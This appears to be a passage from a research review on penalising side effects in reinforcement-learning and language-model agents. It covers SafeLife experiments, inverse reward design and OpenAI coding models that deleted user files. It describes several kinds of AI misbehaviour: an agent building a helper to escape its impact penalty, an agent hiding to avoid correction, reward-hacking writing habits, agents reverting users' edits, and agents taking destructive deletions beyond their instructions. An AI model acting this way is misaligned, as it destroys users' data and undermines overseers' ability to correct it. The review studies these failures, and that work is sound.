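Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. There, each square of a grid holds a living or dead cell, whose next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread a long way. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around the grid and create or destroy adjacent cells. The eight squares around the agent otherwise stay unchanged, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The SafeLife worlds have billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

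The task reward ignores green cells. The researchers scored side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells was from the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to this score, which the agent never sees.

The agent faces four tasks. In append-still-easy, it earns reward for grey cells in marked areas. The append-still task has more green cells in the way, and append-spawn has sources that produce yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

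The researchers used a single auxiliary reward because a separate random reward for every state would have been far too hard to learn here. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to reduce each view of the grid to one number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could collect, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. During those 3.9 million steps, β rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, which let the agent learn the task before the penalty became large enough to stop it moving.

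They compared the penalised agent with four others. Two learned from the task reward alone. One of these used PPO, the same learning algorithm as the penalised agent, and the other used DQN, an older algorithm. A third agent, called Naive, lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. The fourth used attainable utility preservation with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in place of the autoencoder's number.

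| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | The Naive agent, compared with the penalised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| append-still | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

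DQN learned more slowly than the penalised agent but eventually earned more reward on append-still-easy. It did very badly on append-spawn. Replacing the autoencoder with randomly weighted pixels made little difference on three tasks, but on append-spawn it cut side effects by 48% while earning the same reward.

The Naive agent causes few side effects where nothing changes by itself, because the agent causes every difference from the starting state. When yellow cells appear at random, it loses reward for changes it can't prevent and wanders without doing the task. Attainable utility preservation doesn't have this problem, and it also lets the agent move a crate that it can easily move back.

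The size of the benefit is uncertain. The agents were usually tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues repeated append-still-easy with other randomly generated levels, the penalised agent earned 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% on the original levels. The penalty still helped with every number of training levels they tried, including when each episode used a new level.

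### Would one goal be enough elsewhere?

Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes the world worse for most goals, so almost any single goal is enough to detect the damage. Their results fit this explanation only partly. If it were complete, using more goals should have worked at least as well, but four or eight auxiliary functions did worse than one. This surprised them, as did SafeLife needing only one function when a tiny gridworld had needed about five.

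Part of the answer may be that an auxiliary reward built from a one-number summary of the image is easier to learn. The penalty depends on learned values, and the agent had more trouble learning auxiliary rewards built from richer summaries. Turner and colleagues also suspect that the penalty sometimes guided the agent towards the task, since the agent learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. If so, some of the benefit would have nothing to do with preserving abilities.

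The auxiliary reward was also less arbitrary than "randomly generated" suggests. The autoencoder had trained on images of the same levels, so its output depended on what varied in them, and the green patterns were clearly visible. A single number is more likely to reflect damage that is large, visible and bad for most purposes, such as an office fire, than the shredding of one important contract among thousands of files.

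A designer can choose better auxiliary functions. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned from these jobs as the auxiliary values for a more ambitious fourth job. The robot would then lose reward for anything that affected the earlier jobs, including damage nobody had foreseen. The designer has to list activities, which is easier than listing accidents, but the penalty may miss damage to anything those activities don't depend on.

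A SafeLife trial with one function took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO, and each additional function added a million training steps.

Even a good set of functions measures only what the agent could do, so this method protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. A robot that locks its owner out of the kitchen but can still open the door itself loses almost no reward, because it can do nearly everything it could do before. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes instead measuring people's power to achieve their goals and having the AI system increase it. That would count the locked kitchen as a loss, but it requires a model of what people can do and how they respond to the system.

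### Keeping later tasks achievable

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with the reason side effects matter, which they take to be that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore reward the agent for leaving later tasks achievable:

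β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps task i would take from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as though the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. In the experiments, each possible task was to reach one particular state, and all tasks were equally likely.

This simple version encourages interference, because taking away a person's sushi keeps later tasks involving sushi achievable. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start, and a later task counts only once both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent N′, the task is worth

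γ^max(N, N′)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs three steps to complete a task. If the real agent needs five, the task is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the real agent needs only one, it has to wait for the reference agent, so the task is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the sushi is gone in the reference agent's world, tasks involving it are worth nothing, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

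The formula implies that, in a deterministic environment, an agent with no task reward has no incentive to interfere. The larger of N and N′ can't be less than N′, so no policy can make a later task worth more than it is to an agent that follows the baseline policy. Following the baseline is therefore optimal. In such environments, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The new contribution is mainly to derive that penalty from the aim of preserving the ability to pursue other goals, and to define interference exactly.

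Chance makes the filter harder to apply. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone if they are going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase itself if they aren't. It therefore has to compare its world with the one in which the same person makes the same movements. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

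They set β to the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, without using a hidden safety score as the relative reachability experiments had. With exact calculation and a baseline policy, the agent caused no side effects and no interference in four gridworlds. In a fifth, with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced the average number of side effects per episode from 3 to about 1. In the two-box version, where the exact method caused none, the approximation averaged 0.53.

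Robot planners use a similar idea for efficiency. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that has to put specific blocks in specific coloured areas, one task at a time. If it plans only for the current task, it moves an unwanted block into an area it will have to clear for the next one. A planner that includes the expected effort of later tasks puts the block elsewhere to begin with.

### When the true objective comes later

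*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns later correction into a problem with a definite solution. The agent starts with probabilities for what its true reward function might be. A person later reveals the true one, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. In one example, a driver waiting for a customer does well to stay where many likely trips begin.

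Suppose a robot gains 1.25 by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. If there is a 10% chance that the true objective requires the vase, which would then be worth 20, breaking it loses 2 on average, so the robot should go around. This loss follows from the probability and the vase's value, without anyone choosing a penalty.

If the agent has the same probability p of learning the true objective at each step, the best policy until then is the one that maximises

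(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the reward in state s averaged over the possible objectives, and V̄(s) is the average return the agent could get from s if it knew which objective was true. The weight on future ability relative to present reward is p/(1 − p), which plays the part of β. It is 1/9 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5.

This supports penalising lost abilities, but not gained ones. V̄ has no absolute value around it, so the agent should become as capable as it can. This follows because the model assumes the agent can't influence when the person reveals the objective. An agent in a real factory might hide to avoid correction, which was the original argument for penalising gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this danger and don't derive attainable utility preservation from their model. They write that choosing the baseline and which changes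 to count "remains more of an art than a science".

They also used the model to score agents in the crate and pacing-person gridworlds. Each agent followed its policy for ten steps, and they then calculated how well it could do under an objective it had not seen. Across 1,000 random objectives, an agent trained with attainable utility preservation beat an ordinary agent 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in the pacing-person world. The test favoured attainable utility preservation, because its auxiliary functions came from the same random distribution as the objectives.

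When the objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the penalised agent won by 472 and 495 points. When the objective was reversed, it lost by only 2 and 20 points, so it had kept the ability to do either. Removing the absolute value from the penalty in theory rewards the agent for losing abilities, but it produced the same policies, which is hard to explain.

### A helper that escapes the penalty

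Armstrong (2020) argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can avoid the penalty by building another agent. In his example, a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary function rewards the first press of a red button, and parts for a second robot lie nearby.

The first robot assembles the second and programs it to stand still for two turns and then pursue the first robot's goal. Each step of assembly and programming leaves the red button exactly as far away as doing nothing would, so the auxiliary value never differs from its no-op value and the penalty is zero. The first robot then does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the second can act without penalty.

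Looking further ahead does not always help. If the designer simulates some policy after each action, the first robot can program the second to protect the first robot's auxiliary value as long as the first robot follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails when the simulated policy is to do nothing. The first robot actually does nothing once the second is running, so the second can't distinguish the simulation from reality.

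An inaction baseline from the start of the episode restricts the helper more, but the helper can still avoid some penalties because they depend on how easily the first robot could press the red button. If the first robot walks close to the button, it gains the ability to press it and loses reward. Its helper can walk past the button without changing what the first robot could do. Armstrong describes this as a change from forbidding the power to do something to forbidding only the act. Penalties for lost ability work better. If the first robot gives away its legs, it loses reward because it can no longer reach the red button, unless the helper obeys its orders.

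To fix this by including the helper's abilities in the penalty, the designer would have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong compares the helper with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither can turn aside, the boulder because of its momentum and the helper because of its programming, so it is unclear why the penalty should consider what the helper could have done but not what the boulder could have done. The agent also doesn't strictly need a helper. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass close to the red button without becoming able to press it.

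A designer could instead penalise the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. The agent would then receive a large penalty for creating a helper that did the task. But it would receive no penalty for breaking a vase unrelated to the task, so this gives up the protection against side effects.

The argument matters most for capable agents. The agents in SafeLife learned by trial and error, and nothing in SafeLife can build a second player. But an agent that writes and runs programs can make a helper with a few lines of code.

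### Low impact as one rule among five

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes attainable utility preservation in a proposal for corrigible AI systems, which accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. They are weighted so that the agent gives up any amount of task reward to avoid violating one of the first four.

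The low-impact term allows for an agent that can't observe everything. It is

−(1/k) · Σ | E_before[uᵢ] − E_after[uᵢ] |

where u₁ to u_k are auxiliary measures between 0 and 1, and the two averages use the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. If one measure is whether the power supply works, and the agent's confidence in this falls from 0.95 to 0.70, that measure contributes 0.25 to the sum. The formula treats doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. Where other people and machines are also changing things, the agent may therefore lose reward for their changes.

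Ranking low impact above task reward also brings back the omelette problem. If task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact that matters is 0.1, the weight on low impact has to be more than 20 times the weight on the task. An agent choosing what to propose to its overseer would then prefer doing nothing to breaking an egg, unless the auxiliary measures exclude eggs.

Nayebi handles helpers by requiring every agent the system creates to inherit the same five objectives. His model labels the actions that create agents, so the rule is easy to state. Armstrong's boulder example is an objection to that labelling, because outside the model somebody has to decide which programs and machines count as agents.

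The proposal has proofs but no experiments. One theorem bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five objectives with small errors. Nayebi considers the low-impact measure practical for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, but leaves applying it to agents that use tools for hours as an open problem.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a related penalty on language-model agents. In a text-based game, it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without reducing the reward. They replaced the auxiliary values with scores from smaller language models, each of which rated actions for a named concern such as harm or honesty. They did this partly because the original method requires the agent to work out the best it could do for every auxiliary goal. The result supports comparing an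 action with a cautious alternative, but it doesn't test whether preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals would protect anything that nobody had named.

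## Can an agent learn what people would count as a side effect?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation use no information about which changes people mind. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether an agent can learn to avoid them with people in the loop. Researchers have tried to infer what people mind from several sources, including the reward function the designer has already written.

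### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so her reward function covers those but not lava. The robot then operates in a place that has lava.

Their agent doesn't take the written reward as the definition of what Alice wants. It works out which intended reward functions could have led her to write this one. The assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if the resulting behaviour suits her in the training environment:

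P(written | intended) ∝ exp(κ · U)

U is the expected return of a robot that follows the written reward function in the training environment, measured by the intended reward function. The number κ represents how reliable a designer Alice is, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each possible reward function is the intended one, given the written one.

Suppose Alice's reward is 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square. In training, the agent keeps to the dirt. This behaviour would fit badly with an intended reward function that favoured grass, so the agent gives such a function a low probability. But the training map has no lava, so no behaviour there depends on what lava is worth. If the agent initially gives equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or 10, Alice's reward function doesn't change those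 probabilities.

The robot now has to choose between a short route, with three dirt squares and one lava square, and a long route with six dirt squares.

| Intended value of a lava square | Return from the short route | Return from the long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 4 |
| Worst case | −3 | 4 |

An agent that maximised the average of the candidate reward functions would still cross the lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst case, and it takes the long route. They measure each candidate reward function relative to the average terrain of the training map, so when in doubt the agent keeps to terrain like that in its training.

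In the simpler tests, the robot had a sensor for lava but no reliable reward for it. In a harder version, it had no lava sensor. Each square produced 50 measurements, and the designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious agent still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both agents did worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program was quite likely to label some lava square as a target.

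The method depends on Alice's written reward being about right in the environment she wrote it for. If the training map had contained lava, and the agent had walked over it without Alice noticing, it would have counted this as evidence that she didn't mind. So the method doesn't protect a vase that a designer overlooks in her own test room, and the more reliable the agent believes her to be, the more confident it is that breaking the vase is acceptable.

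Worst-case planning also makes the agent avoid good surprises. If the new terrain were gold instead of lava, the table would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also note that their method needs small environments, because its inference step includes solving a planning problem, and that the candidate reward functions must include one close to the true one. Worst-case planning over possible rewards is still used. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under the worst of a range of plausible reward functions, and one version produces explicit weights that people can inspect.

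### What an intact vase reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, so she has probably been avoiding it.

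Suppose Alice would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day if she didn't care about it, and would never break it if she did. The chance that it is still whole after 20 days is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, if she doesn't care, and 1 if she does. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase whole should be 1/1.12, or 89%, confident that she cares.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to whole reward functions. For each candidate, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have brought about the present state, assuming she usually chooses the better action. It then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most probable and combines it with the task reward. Shah and colleagues compared the result with two penalties in five tests in small simulated worlds. The task reward alone failed all five.

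| Test | Penalty on any difference from the start | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples to harvest, with no task reward | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Toy train that needs a battery, with no task reward for running it | Failed | Failed | Passed |
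| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In the second test, the agent with the simple penalty broke the train at once to stop its position from changing. The battery test shows the main advantage of inferring preferences. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discouraged it. The inferring agent inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice was willing to use batteries.

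The method failed the last test because Alice would never have gone near the vase, whether or not she cared about it. The vase would have been intact either way, so the robot still considered both possibilities equally likely. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes it considered for her went past the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been in the room. If it believes she arrived two days ago, its confidence in the vase example is only 1/1.81, or 55%. Overestimating the time makes it surer of what to avoid but worse at inferring tasks. For example, if it thinks Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that she doesn't want apples much. It is doubtful whether a robot should take on inferred tasks at all, because it may pursue them instead of the one Alice gave it.

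Shah and colleagues gave the robot the rules of each world and a hand-picked list of relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced these with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. From a single state, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator. This is a harder setting than a gridworld, but reproducing a skill is a different goal from avoiding side effects. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places the idea in a general framework, in which the agent interprets the state of a room as a choice people made, much as it would interpret a reward or punishment from them.

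Some preferences leave no such evidence. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots and more for very capable systems.

### Asking which things may change

An agent can also ask before it acts. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. The agent leaves features in the last group alone until someone says it may change them.

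Asking about everything would be tedious, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. It does this by planning as if every unknown feature were free to change, then forbidding some of the planned changes and planning again. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route dirties a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the next best routes involve opening a door and, in some cases, moving one of two boxes. The robot need not ask about the building's third box or its other door, because no answer about them would lead the robot to touch them.

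If the person will answer only a few questions, the agent has to choose which of the relevant ones to ask. Suppose it has a safe route of 12 steps. A route across the carpet would take 4 steps and one through the door would take 7, and it may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was allowed. It then walks 12 steps when asking about the door would have given it a 7-step route, so its regret is 12 − 7 = 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was allowed, and its regret is 12 − 4 = 8. It therefore asks about the carpet, because that question has the smaller maximum regret.

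Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and took less time. A simpler method that built the question greedily did nearly as well for short questions but worse as they grew longer. When the agent could ask about nearly all the carpets, the choice of method hardly mattered.

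This method assumes that the agent already has a safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, covers the case where it doesn't. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

Asking a person in advance can prevent the first accident, but the agent needs a complete model of what its actions change, because it can't ask about a feature the model leaves out. The person must also know the answer beforehand. The basic method treats each answer as independent, so an agent given permission to move one box learns nothing about whether it may move the next.

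### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that learns about side effects once it is at work. It collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions nobody has judged, and plans again with the predicted penalties.

Saisubramanian and colleagues keep these penalties separate from the task reward, which may be in different units. They set a slack, the largest loss on the task that the user will accept. Suppose pushing a box over the rug takes 20 minutes and going round takes 23. The agent considers every policy that takes up to 20 minutes plus the slack and picks the one with the smallest side-effect penalty. It goes round if the slack is at least 3 minutes, but with a slack of 2 minutes it can't avoid the rug completely.

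Once the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids them all. It solves the task with every action allowed, solves it again without the harmful actions, and takes the difference between the two results. If the second problem has no solution, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack. One weakness is that the agent will use all of the slack even for a tiny improvement, such as spending 30 spare minutes to keep one last speck off the rug.

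One study compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks. In one, the agent pushed a box over various surfaces. In the other, it drove past puddles, and splashing a pedestrian was worse than splashing an empty pavement.

| Feedback | What a person has to do | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Score randomly chosen actions | Large reduction after 500 answers |
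| Strict approval | Reject any such action that has a side effect | Large reduction after 500 answers |
| Lenient approval | Reject only those with severe side effects | Mild side effects remained |
| Corrections | Watch the agent and replace bad actions | Good results from few samples |
| Demonstrations | Perform the task | Better than no feedback, but unreliable even with many demonstrations |
| Exploration | Specify the penalties in a simulator | Good results after a moderate number of episodes |

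Strict approval did worse when every route caused some side effect, because it rejects mild and severe ones alike, so the agent has no basis for preferring the mild ones. Corrections and demonstrations also bias the agent, which treats every action other than the one the person chose as unacceptable, though several may have been fine.

More feedback didn't help much when the agent couldn't perceive what made an action a side effect. Without information about the floor surface, it received approval for pushing the box in one place and disapproval in another, and couldn't explain the difference. The method also covers only side effects that appear immediately, so it wouldn't catch a leak that ruins the ceiling a week later. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to harms that are undesirable but not dangerous.

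If the rug covers the whole floor, no policy can keep it clean. One proposal for such cases is for the person to change the surroundings instead, for example by laying a protective sheet over the rug. In the box-pushing simulation, watching at most five of the agent's runs was enough to choose a change that prevented the side effects.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) tries to reduce the demands on the person by having the agent choose both where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The agent groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a kind of feedback based on how much it has learned from that kind, how much effort it requires, and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated tasks, its side-effect penalties were similar to or lower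 than those of the comparison methods. Learning from corrections alone needed the least feedback, but somebody had to watch the agent constantly.

This version uses fixed weights instead of a slack, so it doesn't limit how much worse the agent does on the task. In a simulated city where the robot could not avoid all damage to the grass, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 49, close to the average of 51 for an agent that knew the true penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated most of the feedback and assumed that people answer immediately and correctly.

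### Penalties added as bad habits appear

For a language model, the unwanted changes may be writing habits that appear only during training. Developers often train language models on the score of a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Some habits can raise this score without improving the answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for such habits and write penalties against them while training continues.

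Every five training steps, this proposer reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups of answers to the same prompt. It looks for faults in the answers that scored above their group's average, because the reward model already discourages the others. It describes each fault precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single answer. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and a second check rejects it if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty enters the list at a time. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers in a step triggers it.

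A smaller language model judges every training answer against the active list, and the answer receives

r − 0.5 · n

where r is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties it triggers. An answer that scores 1.3 but shows two bad habits therefore ends up with 0.3, below a plain answer that scores 0.9.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They used separate benchmarks to check whether the answers really improved.

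| Task and benchmark scale | Reward model only, best and final score | With evolving penalties, best and final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| Creative writing, 0 to 100 | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The proposer's model also judged both benchmarks, which could have biased the scores towards the penalised answers, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result.

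The proposer found 20 bad habits in counselling, such as asking several questions at once, and 15 in creative writing. It reintroduced only one retired penalty, against excessively long stories, which it added at step 25 and again at step 45. Habits probably returned more often than this count suggests. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, target some form of unrequested explanation about a symptom or technique. Either the check for duplicates missed the overlap, or the habit came back after its penalty was retired and the proposer gave it a new name.

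Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 additional comparisons that favoured answers without the known habits, but this did not solve the problem. When they trained the counsellor on the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. With evolving penalties, the proposer found mostly different habits from before.

The method can't prevent a bad habit from appearing, because the proposer has to detect it first. It also relies on a language model to decide what counts as a fault. One accepted penalty applies to replies that start with "Nice" or "Okay, so", though some patients might like these openings. The judge can penalise only the faults it recognises, which matters if training favours less visible ones.

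### What each method asks of people

| Method | What people provide | Side effects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward function that works in training, and a description of the training environment | Those the designer overlooked in training |
| Inference from the initial state | Nothing beyond having lived there | Those that people had no chance to cause, or whose prevention they had no part in |
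| Questions about features | A few answers before the agent acts | Those outside the agent's model |
| Learning from feedback | Judgements, corrections or demonstrations | Delayed ones, and those that depend on something the agent can't perceive |
| Evolving penalties | Preference comparisons for the reward model | Those the proposer hasn't seen or doesn't regard as faults |

The robot vacuum cleaner that smeared animal faeces around a house would be a hard case for all of these methods. If its model had no feature for faeces, the robot couldn't ask the owner about them or infer from a clean floor that the owner wanted them kept off it. The owner could stop the robot with a correction, but only if they were at home and watching. A proposer would need records of several such accidents before it wrote a penalty. Inverse reward design could in principle prevent even the first accident, if the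 sensors showed that the patch was unlike any floor in training, but it would also keep the robot off a new doormat.

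## How are side effects penalised in training language-model agents?

Developers of coding agents can name at least one accident in advance, the loss of a user's data, whereas nobody had named the vacuum cleaner's accident beforehand. But they can't name every way an agent can cause data loss. An agent asked to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may run a command that permanently deletes files, and at other times the same command is exactly what the user wanted.

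### Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone

According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes made by a user. For example, if someone edits a file while an agent is working on it, the agent may restore the old version and erase the person's edits.

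OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the training of GPT-5.3-Codex. This user made edits that conflicted with the model's own, and the model received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the model asks about conflicting edits before continuing.

This is a reward for avoiding the harm, not a penalty for causing it. Under the training method that, as *RLVP* notes, most developers of such agents now use, the two have the same effect. The method runs the same task several times and compares the results. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and its advantage is its reward minus the average of its group:

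Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Training makes the actions in a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the simulated user edits a file in each of four rollouts, and the model reverts the edit in one of them.

| Rollout | Reward of 1 for leaving the edit | Advantage | Penalty of 1 for reverting it | Advantage |
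|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that leave the edit | 1 each | +0.25 each | 0 each | +0.25 each |
| One that reverts it | 0 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |

Every rollout gets 1 more under the reward than under the penalty, and subtracting the group's average removes any amount that all the rollouts share. OpenAI mentions only "positive reinforcement" and doesn't name its algorithm, but if it compares rollouts within a group, the model learns the same thing from the reward as from the penalty. The two can differ if the simulated user edits files in only some of the rollouts. If the designer rewards only the rollouts that encounter an edit and leave it alone, the model also has a reason to look for edits.

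Under either scheme, the model learns nothing when all the rollouts in a group behave alike, because every advantage is then zero. If the model reverts an edit in one in a thousand rollouts, and each group has eight rollouts, only 0.8% of groups contain a case to learn from. Simulated conflicts make the harmful act common enough to train against, but only in conflicts that someone has thought to simulate.

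### Sparing the data and finishing the task

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how well later models avoid overwriting data. OpenAI puts user changes and data in the files of a difficult task, then checks whether they are still there at the end. It had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train the model to be cautious without those prompts, so that it could work more independently.

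| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and got the task right | Share of careful attempts that got the task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

An agent that did nothing would score 1 for avoidance and 0 for the combined measure, so avoidance alone is a poor guide to whether training has worked. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the user's data alone, but the two were equally good at leaving it alone while completing the task. When these models left the data alone, they failed the task about half the time. The scores don't distinguish failures caused by too much caution from failures on tasks that were too hard.

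Sol still overwrote something in 17% of the tests. OpenAI designed them to provoke overwriting, so ordinary users should see it much less often.

### The deleted home directories

Within days, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. One of them, the AI investor Matt Shumer, lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reviewing the work reportedly got the value of $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal files, wrong and then ran a command that deleted the whole directory. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automatically generated incident record, also mentions lost databases.

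Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, said on 16 July that the deletions happened most often when the user had given the agent full access and turned off its sandbox, which normally confines it to the project folder (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux said the model tried to point $HOME at a temporary directory and then, in an "honest mistake", deleted the real home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI put the number of cases at "a handful".

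OpenAI had trained its models against this harm only where it came from reverting other people's changes. The $HOME mistake involved no conflicting edit, and learning not to revert changes gives a model no practice in checking what a delete command will remove. A penalty for lost files, whatever the cause, would have covered both cases. But it could have changed the model only if the $HOME mistake had occurred during training, and OpenAI describes the mistake as extremely rare.

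Slashdot quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions to the model), guide more users towards safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the software around the model. None of these remedies requires retraining. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw in Codex, its coding tool, that let a clean-up routine for temporary directories delete real files.

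### How often newer models overstep

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI took recorded coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to some point, and had each model produce the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded any bad behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

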